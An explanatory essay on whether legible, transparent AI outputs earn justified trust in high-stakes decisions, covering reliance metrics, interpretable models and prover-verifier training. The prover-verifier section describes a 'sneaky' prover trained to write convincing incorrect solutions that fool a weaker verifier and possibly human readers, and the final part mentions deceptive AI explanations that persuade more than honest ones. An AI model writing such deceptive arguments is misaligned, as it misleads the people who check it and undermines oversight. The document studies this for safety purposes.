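# Whether legible and transparent AI outputs build justified trust in high-stakes decisions

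## What legibility, trust and appropriate reliance mean

AI systems now advise doctors, lawyers, engineers and officials on decisions where a mistake can do serious harm. Many attach supporting material to their answers, such as reasons, links to sources or a confidence percentage. Designers hope this material will help people follow good advice and overrule bad advice, but researchers disagree on whether it does. Some hold that answers earn trust when people can check them, some that explanations mainly persuade, and some that trust should rest on tested reliability, whatever the screen displays. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about definitions, since the same experiment can count as a success under one definition of "appropriate reliance" and a failure under another.

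Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with a fever, a headache and aching joints. The doctor suspects influenza. A diagnostic program displays "dengue fever, 85%" with three reasons: the patient returned from Thailand nine days ago, his platelet count is low, and he has a faint rash. It also links to a clinical guideline. The doctor has to decide whether to change her diagnosis.

An output is legible to a reader if that reader can check whether it is correct and spot its errors. The doctor can ask about the trip, look up the platelet count and examine the skin, so the doctor would probably catch a false reason. The patient, reading the same screen, could confirm the trip but would not know what a low platelet count implies, so the output is much less legible to him.

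Transparency is the wider practice of disclosing how a system works, how well it performs or why it gave an output. A manufacturer that publishes the program's error rate among returning travellers is being transparent. The figure may be very useful to the doctor, but it doesn't make this particular diagnosis any easier to check.

An explanation is material shown with an answer and presented as the reason the system gave that answer or the reason the answer is right. The three reasons on the screen are an explanation even if one is false or none played any part in producing the 85%. Whether stated reasons reflect what really produced an answer is a separate property, called faithfulness. A sentence such as "the clinical picture resembles dengue" would also be an explanation, but it would add nothing to legibility because it gives the doctor nothing to look up.

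Finally, verifiability is how easily and how surely a person can establish that an answer is right without redoing the whole task. A blood test for the virus would nearly settle the matter, though the doctor would have to wait for the result. The doctor could order that test even if the program displayed only one word, so an answer can be verifiable when the output is hardly legible. Machine-learning researchers have since given checkability a formal definition, and the case for checkable answers draws on it.

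### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, took up these questions long before language models existed. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on autopilots, ship navigation and industrial control. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that can follow from trust. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a controller but leave it off because engaging it takes too long.

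Appropriate reliance on AI advice means accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Both failures also occur with other kinds of automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

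Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. A doctor who reads "85%" and skips the travel history shows automation bias even if the patient does have dengue. The bias can lead to over-reliance, but a doctor can also over-rely on a machine after examining the evidence carefully and misjudging it.

Trust in a system and reliance on it differ often enough to affect how the evidence should be read. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) describes trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect behaviour. A doctor with six patients waiting, for example, may follow a program she thinks is mediocre. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated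 only moderately with how often they followed the system's advice (r = .425), explaining about 18% of the variation. Reported reliance was lower among people who drew on the underlying evidence and higher among those who drew on the system's explanations. Trust questionnaires are therefore weak evidence of how people will respond when the system is wrong.

### When trust fits its object

More trust is not an improvement if it exceeds what the system can do. Lee and See used "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a machine's capability, and added two finer requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust varies with differences in capability. A person who trusts an excellent program and a poor one about equally has low resolution, even if their average level of trust is about right. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or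 moment. If a diagnostic program is good at influenza and bad at dengue, a doctor with high specificity trusts it only on influenza.

Specificity is hard to achieve, even for a system built to monitor it. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1 and reports over-trust when trust exceeds trustworthiness by more than a threshold. One defect they found was that the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark score rather than evidence about the task at hand. A doctor who judges the program by its overall accuracy makes the same error.

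Calibration describes a match between trust and trustworthiness, but not how the match came about. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adds a condition on the cause. It first requires any claim about trust to name a "contract", the specific thing a person trusts the system to do. The doctor might trust the program to recognise influenza but not to keep records private. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil it. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and otherwise unwarranted.

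A user might trust an AI system because its interface is polished. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so this user will often be right. But if an engineer secretly degraded the model and left the interface alone, the user's trust would stay the same, which shows that it is unwarranted. Researchers can test for warranted trust in a similar way, by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust is warranted. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), warranted trust will mostly be appropriate, but appropriate trust need not be warranted. Justified trust combines the two. It is based on evidence of the system's actual reliability, and it rises and falls with that evidence.

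Jacovi and colleagues distinguished two routes to warranted trust, and much of the later dispute is about which of them works. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning. The user must understand how the system really reached its answer, and that process must match what the user already regards as sound. Displayed reasons do not meet either condition by themselves, and a user who does not know what sound reasoning in the field looks like cannot gain intrinsic trust, however simple the system is. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Its weak point is the evaluation, because the tested cases have to resemble the cases on which people will later depend. Good results on hospital patients in Bangkok are little evidence that a program will work for returning tourists in Oslo.

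In another of their examples, which bears directly on legibility, a model is right half the time on a two-way choice, no better than chance. An explanation then shows on which kinds of case the model tends to be right. The explanation doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it lets a user follow the model on those cases and ignore it on the others. A legible output should give users this ability to tell a system's good answers from its bad ones.

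Trust in this sense also requires risk, a condition that many experiments fail to meet. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure this kind of trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. Findings from such participants should be applied to hospitals or courts only with caution.

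### Measuring reliance before and after advice

To see whether advice changed a decision, an experimenter needs to know what the person would have decided without it. In the usual procedure, which comes from research on human advisers, the participant answers, sees the advice and answers again. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) bases its measures on this procedure, and about half of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use them. The measures include only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, which leaves four outcomes.

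| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise how appropriately a person relies on AI advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong. Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would switch only when the advice corrected a mistake, and would always switch in those cases.

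Cases where the doctor's initial answer matches the program's advice are excluded because they don't show whether she relied on it. If she first writes "dengue", the program displays "dengue" and her final answer is "dengue", she may have leaned on the program or ignored it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) follows the same rule in a study where 46 lay participants sorted fictitious patients into common cold, influenza and dengue. Recording only final answers can be misleading. Suppose a doctor never looks at the screen and is right on 70% of two-way choices, whether or not the program is right. Her answers will match the program's correct advice 70% of the time and its wrong advice 30% of the time, so an experimenter who saw only her final answers would credit her with excellent discernment. Random assignment reduces this problem, since two groups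 of equal skill should show the same spurious discernment, and any difference between them is still informative.

An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows why the two ratios should be read together. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. The classifier was right 86% of the time in general, but half its predictions were wrong for the reviews selected for the experiment. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The high self-reliance mostly reflected a reluctance to switch rather than skill at resisting bad advice. Because there were only two possible answers, it means people switched to wrong advice in 28.1% of the relevant cases, almost as often as they switched to right advice. When the researchers highlighted the words that had influenced the classifier, relative AI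 reliance rose to 38.9% and relative self-reliance fell to 69.5%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. This is some sign of better discernment, though the rise was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Trust ratings hardly changed even though behaviour did, moving from 4.45 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

Schoeffer and colleagues object that the answer-first procedure may lead people to cling to their first answer, and that in much real work nobody records an independent judgment before the AI's output appears. If the doctor wrongly suspects influenza and the program agrees, the agreement may stop her from ordering another test, and neither ratio captures that harm. The measures also assume that each answer is simply right or wrong, which a drafted contract or a treatment plan seldom is.

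Researchers also differ on what counts as appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues cite a view on which a person who is right half the time should always defer to a machine that is right 99% of the time, because that gives the best results on average. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) also tie appropriate reliance to situations in which the system is more accurate than people, but their ideal is for people to reject every wrong answer. Judging case by case adds nothing unless people can detect a pattern in the machine's errors, and without one the more accurate decision-maker's answer should always stand. A person who can see such a pattern may outperform the machine, and legibility can help in those cases.

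### Why higher accuracy does not show better-calibrated trust

An invented example makes the central difficulty exact. An AI is right in 80% of cases. Let *a* be the share of its correct advice that a doctor accepts and *b* the share of its wrong advice that she accepts. When she rejects advice she sets it aside and works the case out alone, so she can reject correct advice and still arrive at the right answer. She does so 70% of the time on cases where the AI was right, and 50% of the time on cases where it was wrong. The accuracy of doctor and AI together is

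0.8 × [*a* + 0.7(1 − *a*)] + 0.2 × [0.5(1 − *b*)],

which simplifies to 0.66 + 0.24*a* − 0.10*b*. A doctor who rejects everything scores 66%, one who accepts everything scores 80%, and one who accepts all the correct advice and none of the wrong scores 90%. Call *a* − *b* the acceptance gap: it is zero for anyone who accepts good and bad advice equally often. Now compare three doctors.

| Doctor | *a* | *b* | Acceptance gap | Team accuracy | Errors per 100 cases, AI right | Errors per 100 cases, AI wrong |
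|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 77.8% | 7.2 | 15.0 |
| Brown | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 80.6% | 2.4 | 17.0 |
| Clark | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 82.2% | 4.8 | 13.0 |

Brown is 2.8 points more accurate than Adams but has the same acceptance gap. She accepts more of the AI's advice, both good and bad. Because the AI alone (80%) is more accurate than the doctor alone (66%), relying on it more improves accuracy even when a doctor does so indiscriminately. Brown working with the AI is also more accurate than either the AI or the doctor alone, which is the condition for appropriate reliance under Schemmer and colleagues' formal definition. Brown therefore meets the definition and Adams does not, although they tell good advice from bad equally well. Only Clark's result reflects better discernment. If a hospital introduced explanations and accuracy rose from 77.8% to 80.6%, the improvement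 would be real and welcome, but it would not show that trust had become better calibrated.

How often people follow advice is no better as a sole measure. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right on 66.7% of two-way choices and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. These people score 100% if they override only its mistakes, but 33.3% if they override only its correct answers.

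In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations raised measured appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet the effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. The test could have missed a small improvement in participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong, but the gain in measured appropriate reliance is not evidence of one, and the paper warns against reading it that way.

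Accuracy also weights all errors equally, though they rarely do equal harm in medicine or law. Suppose the AI's mistakes are failures to recognise a dangerous disease, while a doctor who wrongly overrides good advice orders a needless treatment. If a missed disease does five times the harm of a needless treatment, the total harm per 100 cases is 82.2 units for Adams, 87.4 for Brown and 69.8 for Clark. Adams, the least accurate of the three, does less harm than Brown whenever a missed disease is more than 2.4 times as harmful as a needless treatment. If a needless treatment instead does twice the harm of a missed disease, Brown does slightly less harm than Clark, at 21.8 units against 22.6, although Clark is far better at spotting bad advice.

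*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures results in payoffs, which can give each error its own weight, and compares people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It divides people's shortfall into a loss from following the AI too much or too little and a loss from failing to tell cases apart. Simply advising people to defer more or less can reduce the first loss, while legible outputs are supposed to reduce the second.

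## The view that checkable answers earn trust

The case for legible outputs is that they help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) compares such outputs with the written opinions that courts issue to support their rulings. A written opinion sets out the facts the judge accepted, the rule she applied and the steps between them, so the losing side's lawyers can look for a step that fails, which they could not do if she announced only the result. If good lawyers look hard and find no flaw, the quality of the ruling gives them a reason to trust it.

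The comparison also shows how much the argument depends on who checks the answer and under what conditions. The people who scrutinize a court's opinion are trained and have a strong motive to find mistakes, and a higher court can act on what they find. A doctor reading an AI's reasons on a night shift is also trained, but she has much less time and nobody is arguing the other side.

### The argument step by step

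Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding them by hand takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes less than a minute. A wrong answer such as 83 × 93 fails the same check. Anyone who does the multiplication will therefore accept an answer if it is correct and reject it if it is wrong. The argument for checkable answers extends this to harder questions in four steps, and critics dispute each of them.

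| Step | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. | On some problems it is nearly as hard, and even an easier check can cost a busy person more than it is worth. |
| A legible answer exposes its errors. | Fluent reasons can hide errors, especially if developers trained the model on human approval. |
| People who can see errors accept answers selectively. | Many people don't look, or they look and follow the AI anyway. |
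| Their trust therefore follows correctness. | A check covers one answer, while trust in a system needs a tested record. The stated reasons may also have played no part in producing the answer, so they are poor evidence about the next one. |

Tests on language models provide some evidence that checking is easier than solving. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own solutions. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a model that approved every step would score as well at checking as at solving. If 60% of its steps were right, it would agree with the human graders 60% of the time. The three models did better than that, but their scores don't show that checking is easy.

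*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that checking a research mathematics paper may not be much easier than writing it. In its example, a system produces 100 papers a day. If 99% of them were correct, one paper a day would still be wrong on average, and readers would not know which. Ten papers a year would be more useful if each came with a formal proof, which a computer can check line by line. A mathematician would then only have to confirm that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. How hard an answer is to check therefore depends partly on the form people ask for.

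### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that in high-stakes decisions people should be able to read the model itself, not just check its output. She criticizes the use of "black box" models, which are either too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by the company that owns them. Developers often respond to complaints about black boxes by building a simpler model that imitates the original and calling it an explanation. Rudin objects that the imitation must be wrong about the original in some cases, because nobody would need the original if the two always matched. If they match in 90% of cases, a user looking at a single decision cannot tell whether it is one of the other 10%.

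An imitation can also match the original model's predictions while using different information. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a program that used only those two factors could produce a similar pattern.

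Rudin's alternative to COMPAS predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A machine-learning algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they were about as accurate as COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. A judge or defence lawyer could check the inputs to the short rules in a minute. They could also see that the rules leave out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves this out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

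Many researchers assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data that come as meaningful quantities such as ages and counts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them. Her method for finding short rules makes any trade-off explicit by choosing the model that minimises

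share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin also suggests that the law ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

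Rudin's evidence supports the claim that legibility exposes some errors, but not all. A judge can check that the short rules use the right age and number of offences, but not whether the defendant will be arrested again, because nobody can know that yet. The comparison with COMPAS also measures only the accuracy of the two models, not whether judges would make better decisions with the short rules.

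Nobody can reduce a language model that drafts contracts to three rules. Kirchner and colleagues therefore leave the model opaque and try to make each answer legible, so that a reader can easily check it without knowing how the model found it.

### Completeness and soundness

The formal version of the argument uses ideas from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a powerful "prover" tries to convince a much weaker "verifier" that a claim is true. The verifier cannot solve the problem alone, but it can test what the prover offers. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover's answers checkable if two conditions hold.

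Completeness requires that, for every problem, the honest prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it. Soundness requires that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same type could write, even if that prover is trying to deceive the verifier.

A verifier that met both conditions perfectly would accept all of the honest prover's correct answers and no wrong ones, so its acceptance gap would be 1. But soundness requires more than a large average gap. For example, a doctor who rejects 95% of a program's ordinary mistakes could still accept every mistake from a program built to mislead her. No person or neural network meets either condition perfectly, so the researchers look for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of its correct solutions and rarely accepts wrong ones, even from a prover trained to fool it.

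### One round of the prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues turned these definitions into a training method by adapting a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. They trained two models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems with known answers. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions. The smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The researchers trained each model on a different half of the problems.

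The researchers begin each round by training a fresh copy of the verifier on solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The verifier learns to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones to the same problem.

They then hold the verifier fixed and train the prover by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The same model plays two roles, helpful and sneaky, depending on the instruction that comes with each problem. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, but the helpful prover's solutions must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be incorrect.

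Each solution's reward depends on how its score compares with the other scores in its batch. In the invented batch below, the average score is 1. The last two columns show the rewards if the prover had written the batch in the helpful role or the sneaky role.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
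| B (wrong) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C (correct) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D (wrong) | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, solution C loses more than solution B, although C is correct and B is wrong. The researchers chose this rule to put being convincing ahead of being correct. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, the two roles quickly drifted into different writing styles. Their explanation is that the verifier could then use style to guess which role had written a solution, without learning to check the mathematics.

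After each round, the sneaky solutions go into the next verifier's training data, so a trick that worked once tends to stop working. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives an example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 equals 36, an error a reader can spot by redoing the multiplication. By the third round, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to see that the first should have used 3 instead of 5.

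Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game reaches a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness hold. In this version the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. If some wrong solution could still convince the verifier, the sneaky prover would gain by switching to it, so the outcome would not be stable. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real networks are more limited, and training may not find the stable outcome even if one exists.

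### What people could check

The researchers hired 75 contractors to test whether solutions that suit a small model also suit people. For each problem, a contractor had 45 seconds to judge whether a proposed solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers dropped four contractors whose judgments were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments in all.

The researchers first tested a prover trained only to get the right answer. As training went on, its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. According to OpenAI, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors as on solutions from less optimised models. The decline was worst on problems the prover could not reliably solve, where a reader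 most needs to notice mistakes. Some of it may reflect length, since 45 seconds is not long to read several solutions to the same problem.

The helpful prover did better. Over successive rounds it became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they could judge its solutions about as well as the original model's, although the prover solved many more problems.

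These figures are better evidence of discernment than most accuracy scores, because each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. If a contractor approves a share *a* of the correct solutions and a share *b* of the incorrect ones, her accuracy on an even mix is

½(*a* + 1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*).

Someone who approves everything scores 50%, so the contractors could not have improved simply by approving more. An accuracy of 75% means an acceptance gap of 0.5.

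However, the test does not show that people accept answers selectively in their own work. The researchers told and paid the contractors to look for errors. None of the contractors had an opinion to defend or a patient waiting, and most could presumably have solved the problems with more time.

The method also depended on how much weaker the verifier was than the prover. Results were similar when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor and hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause of these failures, but they suspect that a very weak verifier may be unable to check anything, and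 that a prover that closely resembles its verifier can more easily anticipate the verifier's mistakes. Nobody knows where a doctor or an engineer would fall on this scale, and their position would change as models improved.

The weakest evidence concerns deliberate deception. Kirchner and colleagues report that people found the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot in later rounds, which would mean that arguments built to fool a small model also fool people. This result comes from an earlier pilot that they describe as potentially flawed. Ten people judged the solutions over about a month, with a minute allowed for each. They saw the first round's solutions before those from later rounds, so practice could have raised their scores over time, and fatigue could have lowered them enough to explain the whole decline. The same pilot supplied the human judgments for the equal-sized verifier. The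 main experiment showed people only mistakes made by provers trying to be right, so it does not test soundness for human readers.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was easier to check than the prover trained only for correctness, but it got more answers wrong. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, adapting a term from co-author Jan Leike. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from training for correctness alone.

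A 20-point loss of accuracy is large. Suppose a reader with perfect judgment takes 100 answers from the checkable model, accepts the 60 that are right and rejects the 40 that are wrong. Someone who accepts all 100 answers from the more accurate model gets 80 right, but acts on 20 wrong answers without knowing which they are. The first reader acts on none of the AI's errors, but she must solve 20 of the rejected problems herself to get as many right. The checkable model may well be the better choice in a hospital if she can refer the rejected cases to a specialist, but it may not be if she has to decide alone and at once.

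Other research also finds some tension between performance and readability, though the effect varies. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training for correctness alone produced the least legible reasoning in its comparison, though an AI judge scored it only 2.1 points below the starting model's. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained small models on four kinds of written reasoning and asked 100 people to rate the reasoning. Raw reasoning from the model DeepSeek R1 gave the best results in three of the four models they trained, but people rated it the hardest to follow. It scored 3.46 out of 5 for following each step without confusion, while reasoning that an algorithm had built from the relevant facts scored 4.84. However, people who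 rate a text as easy to follow do not necessarily catch its mistakes.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured legibility by what readers could do with the text, using weaker models as the readers. They gave these models longer and longer portions of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often they reached the right answer. Across 12 reasoning models, the more accurate ones tended to produce slightly less useful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model ranked 11th for usefulness, while a model that tied for third in accuracy ranked first. A correlation this weak is consistent with some models being both accurate and easy to follow.

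Kirchner and colleagues suggested that their method might exaggerate how much accuracy a model loses when trained for legibility. Their prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text, so pressure to write clearly may have interfered with its problem-solving. They proposed using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution for readers.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correctness, then froze it. A separate "translator" rewrites each solution in a checkable form with the same final answer. A sneaky translator, which is given the true answer so that it can avoid it, tries to write convincing proofs of wrong answers, and a small verifier learns to distinguish these from the first translator's solutions. Kim and Lee also removed the requirement that the prover be correct from the definition of completeness, leaving only the requirement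 that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct. A system can therefore be checkable even though it sometimes gets problems wrong.

| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. Kim and Lee call such a translator "faithful", but they mean only that the two answers match. The translator can present a derivation that the solver never used, so its text may not show how the solver reached its answer.

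Whether the system avoids the tax depends on whether people can check the translations, which Kim and Lee did not test. They observed that the text generally became shorter and more structured, but this doesn't show that readers catch more errors. The solver is wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator has to write up those answers too. In the theoretical game, a translator with a wrong answer has to make it convincing, just as the sneaky translator does. The reward Kim and Lee used in training partly counters this, because once a translation of a wrong answer scores above average, a higher score earns it a smaller reward. Only a test with human readers could show whether people notice the mistakes that remain.

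The comparison with the older game is also uncertain. Kim and Lee's version of that game lost nearly 35 points compared with the solver, much more than the 20 in the original research, and they started from a much weaker model. They say that combining the two tasks may not be the only cause of the loss. Their prover wrote its proof without space to reason first, which may also have hurt its accuracy.

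### Tests on harder tasks

Grade-school arithmetic is very different from a diagnosis or a legal brief. Later studies with people have used harder material, though with different designs. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants with at least some university education looked for errors in chains of AI reasoning. They tended to do better with interactive displays than with plain text for most of the nine error types, but the difference was not statistically significant for any single type.

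In research mathematics, expert checking is slower and involves many people. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reviewed assessments of the main results in a collection of AI-generated proofs that OpenAI had published. It found no confirmed, unresolved substantive errors, but it acknowledged that gaps might remain and warned against assuming that people had independently reconstructed every informal proof. It based its confidence on a combination of computer-checked formal proofs, reconstruction by mathematicians, reuse of the results in other work and public correction. Written reasoning makes most of these checks possible.

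Even experts may find AI-written proofs unfamiliar. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI systems tended to rebuild results from basic facts where mathematicians would cite an established shortcut, and suggests this may be why the proofs seem less intuitive. Mathematicians who know about this tendency could learn to expect it, and would then find the same proofs more legible.

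If no one can check a long argument all at once, a reader might check small parts of it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out what this can guarantee when the person checking makes mistakes. The person asks for one detail at a time, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it after enough have passed. More checks make it less likely that a false claim is accepted, but more likely that a true one is rejected. For example, if each check, allowing for human error, passes a false claim at most half the time and a true claim 98% of the time, then after five checks a false claim has at most a 3.1% chance of being accepted and a true one about a 90% chance. After ten checks, the figures are 0.1% and 82%.

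These guarantees need a known chance that each check will catch a false claim, however the AI responds. Some tasks allow this. For example, an organiser checking a conference schedule for clashes can pick requirements at random and compare them with the room bookings. A doctor who asks a program to defend a diagnosis does not know that chance, and may learn very little from a fluent answer. Zhang and colleagues tested related procedures only with language models both giving and checking the answers, and the accepted answers were more accurate for some tasks and models but not others.

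*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 participants in total, that tested people on questions outside their expertise. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading AI arguments. When two copies of a model argued for opposite statements, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). When a single model argued for one statement, which was sometimes the false one, accuracy did not change detectably (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

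The researchers had not trained either set of arguments to be checkable, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Still, most AI products are more like the single advocate than the debate, since they offer one answer and reasons for it. In this experiment, reading a one-sided case did not help people tell whether it was true.

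## The view that explanations persuade more than they inform

A second group of researchers expects most AI explanations to present a one-sided case that leaves readers no better at telling true statements from false ones. These researchers accept that people want reasons and often think better of a system that gives them. But they claim that reasons make people more willing to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong, and make them feel they understand more.

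A little probability makes the claim exact. Suppose a diagnostic program is right in 80% of cases, which puts the odds that any one answer is right at 4 to 1. A doctor reads the explanation that comes with an answer and finds it convincing. Writing P(A | B) for the chance of A given B, the odds should then become

4 × P(convincing explanation | right answer) ÷ P(convincing explanation | wrong answer).

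If 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers come with convincing explanations, a convincing explanation raises the odds that an answer is right from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92%. If 90% of both do, the odds stay at 4:1, and a doctor who feels surer after reading the explanation has no new evidence to justify that confidence. Language models can write a fluent case for almost any conclusion, so critics expect wrong answers to come with convincing explanations about as often as right ones, unless something prevents it.

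### How an explanation persuades without informing

Readers often take fluency as a sign of truth. This is somewhat reasonable with human writers, because someone who doesn't know a subject usually struggles to explain it coherently. But a language model can write a coherent explanation with or without that knowledge, and *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes fluent, coherent wording as a cue that makes wrong answers persuasive. According to studies reviewed in *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), plausible advice can lead people to trust incorrect information, especially when they know little about the subject. A patient would therefore be more likely than a doctor to trust incorrect medical advice.

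*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reviews research suggesting that language models persuade people more with logical arguments than with emotional ones. The style that looks easiest to check may therefore be the most persuasive, even when nobody checks it. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that explanations can make a deceptive system more convincing than an honest one.

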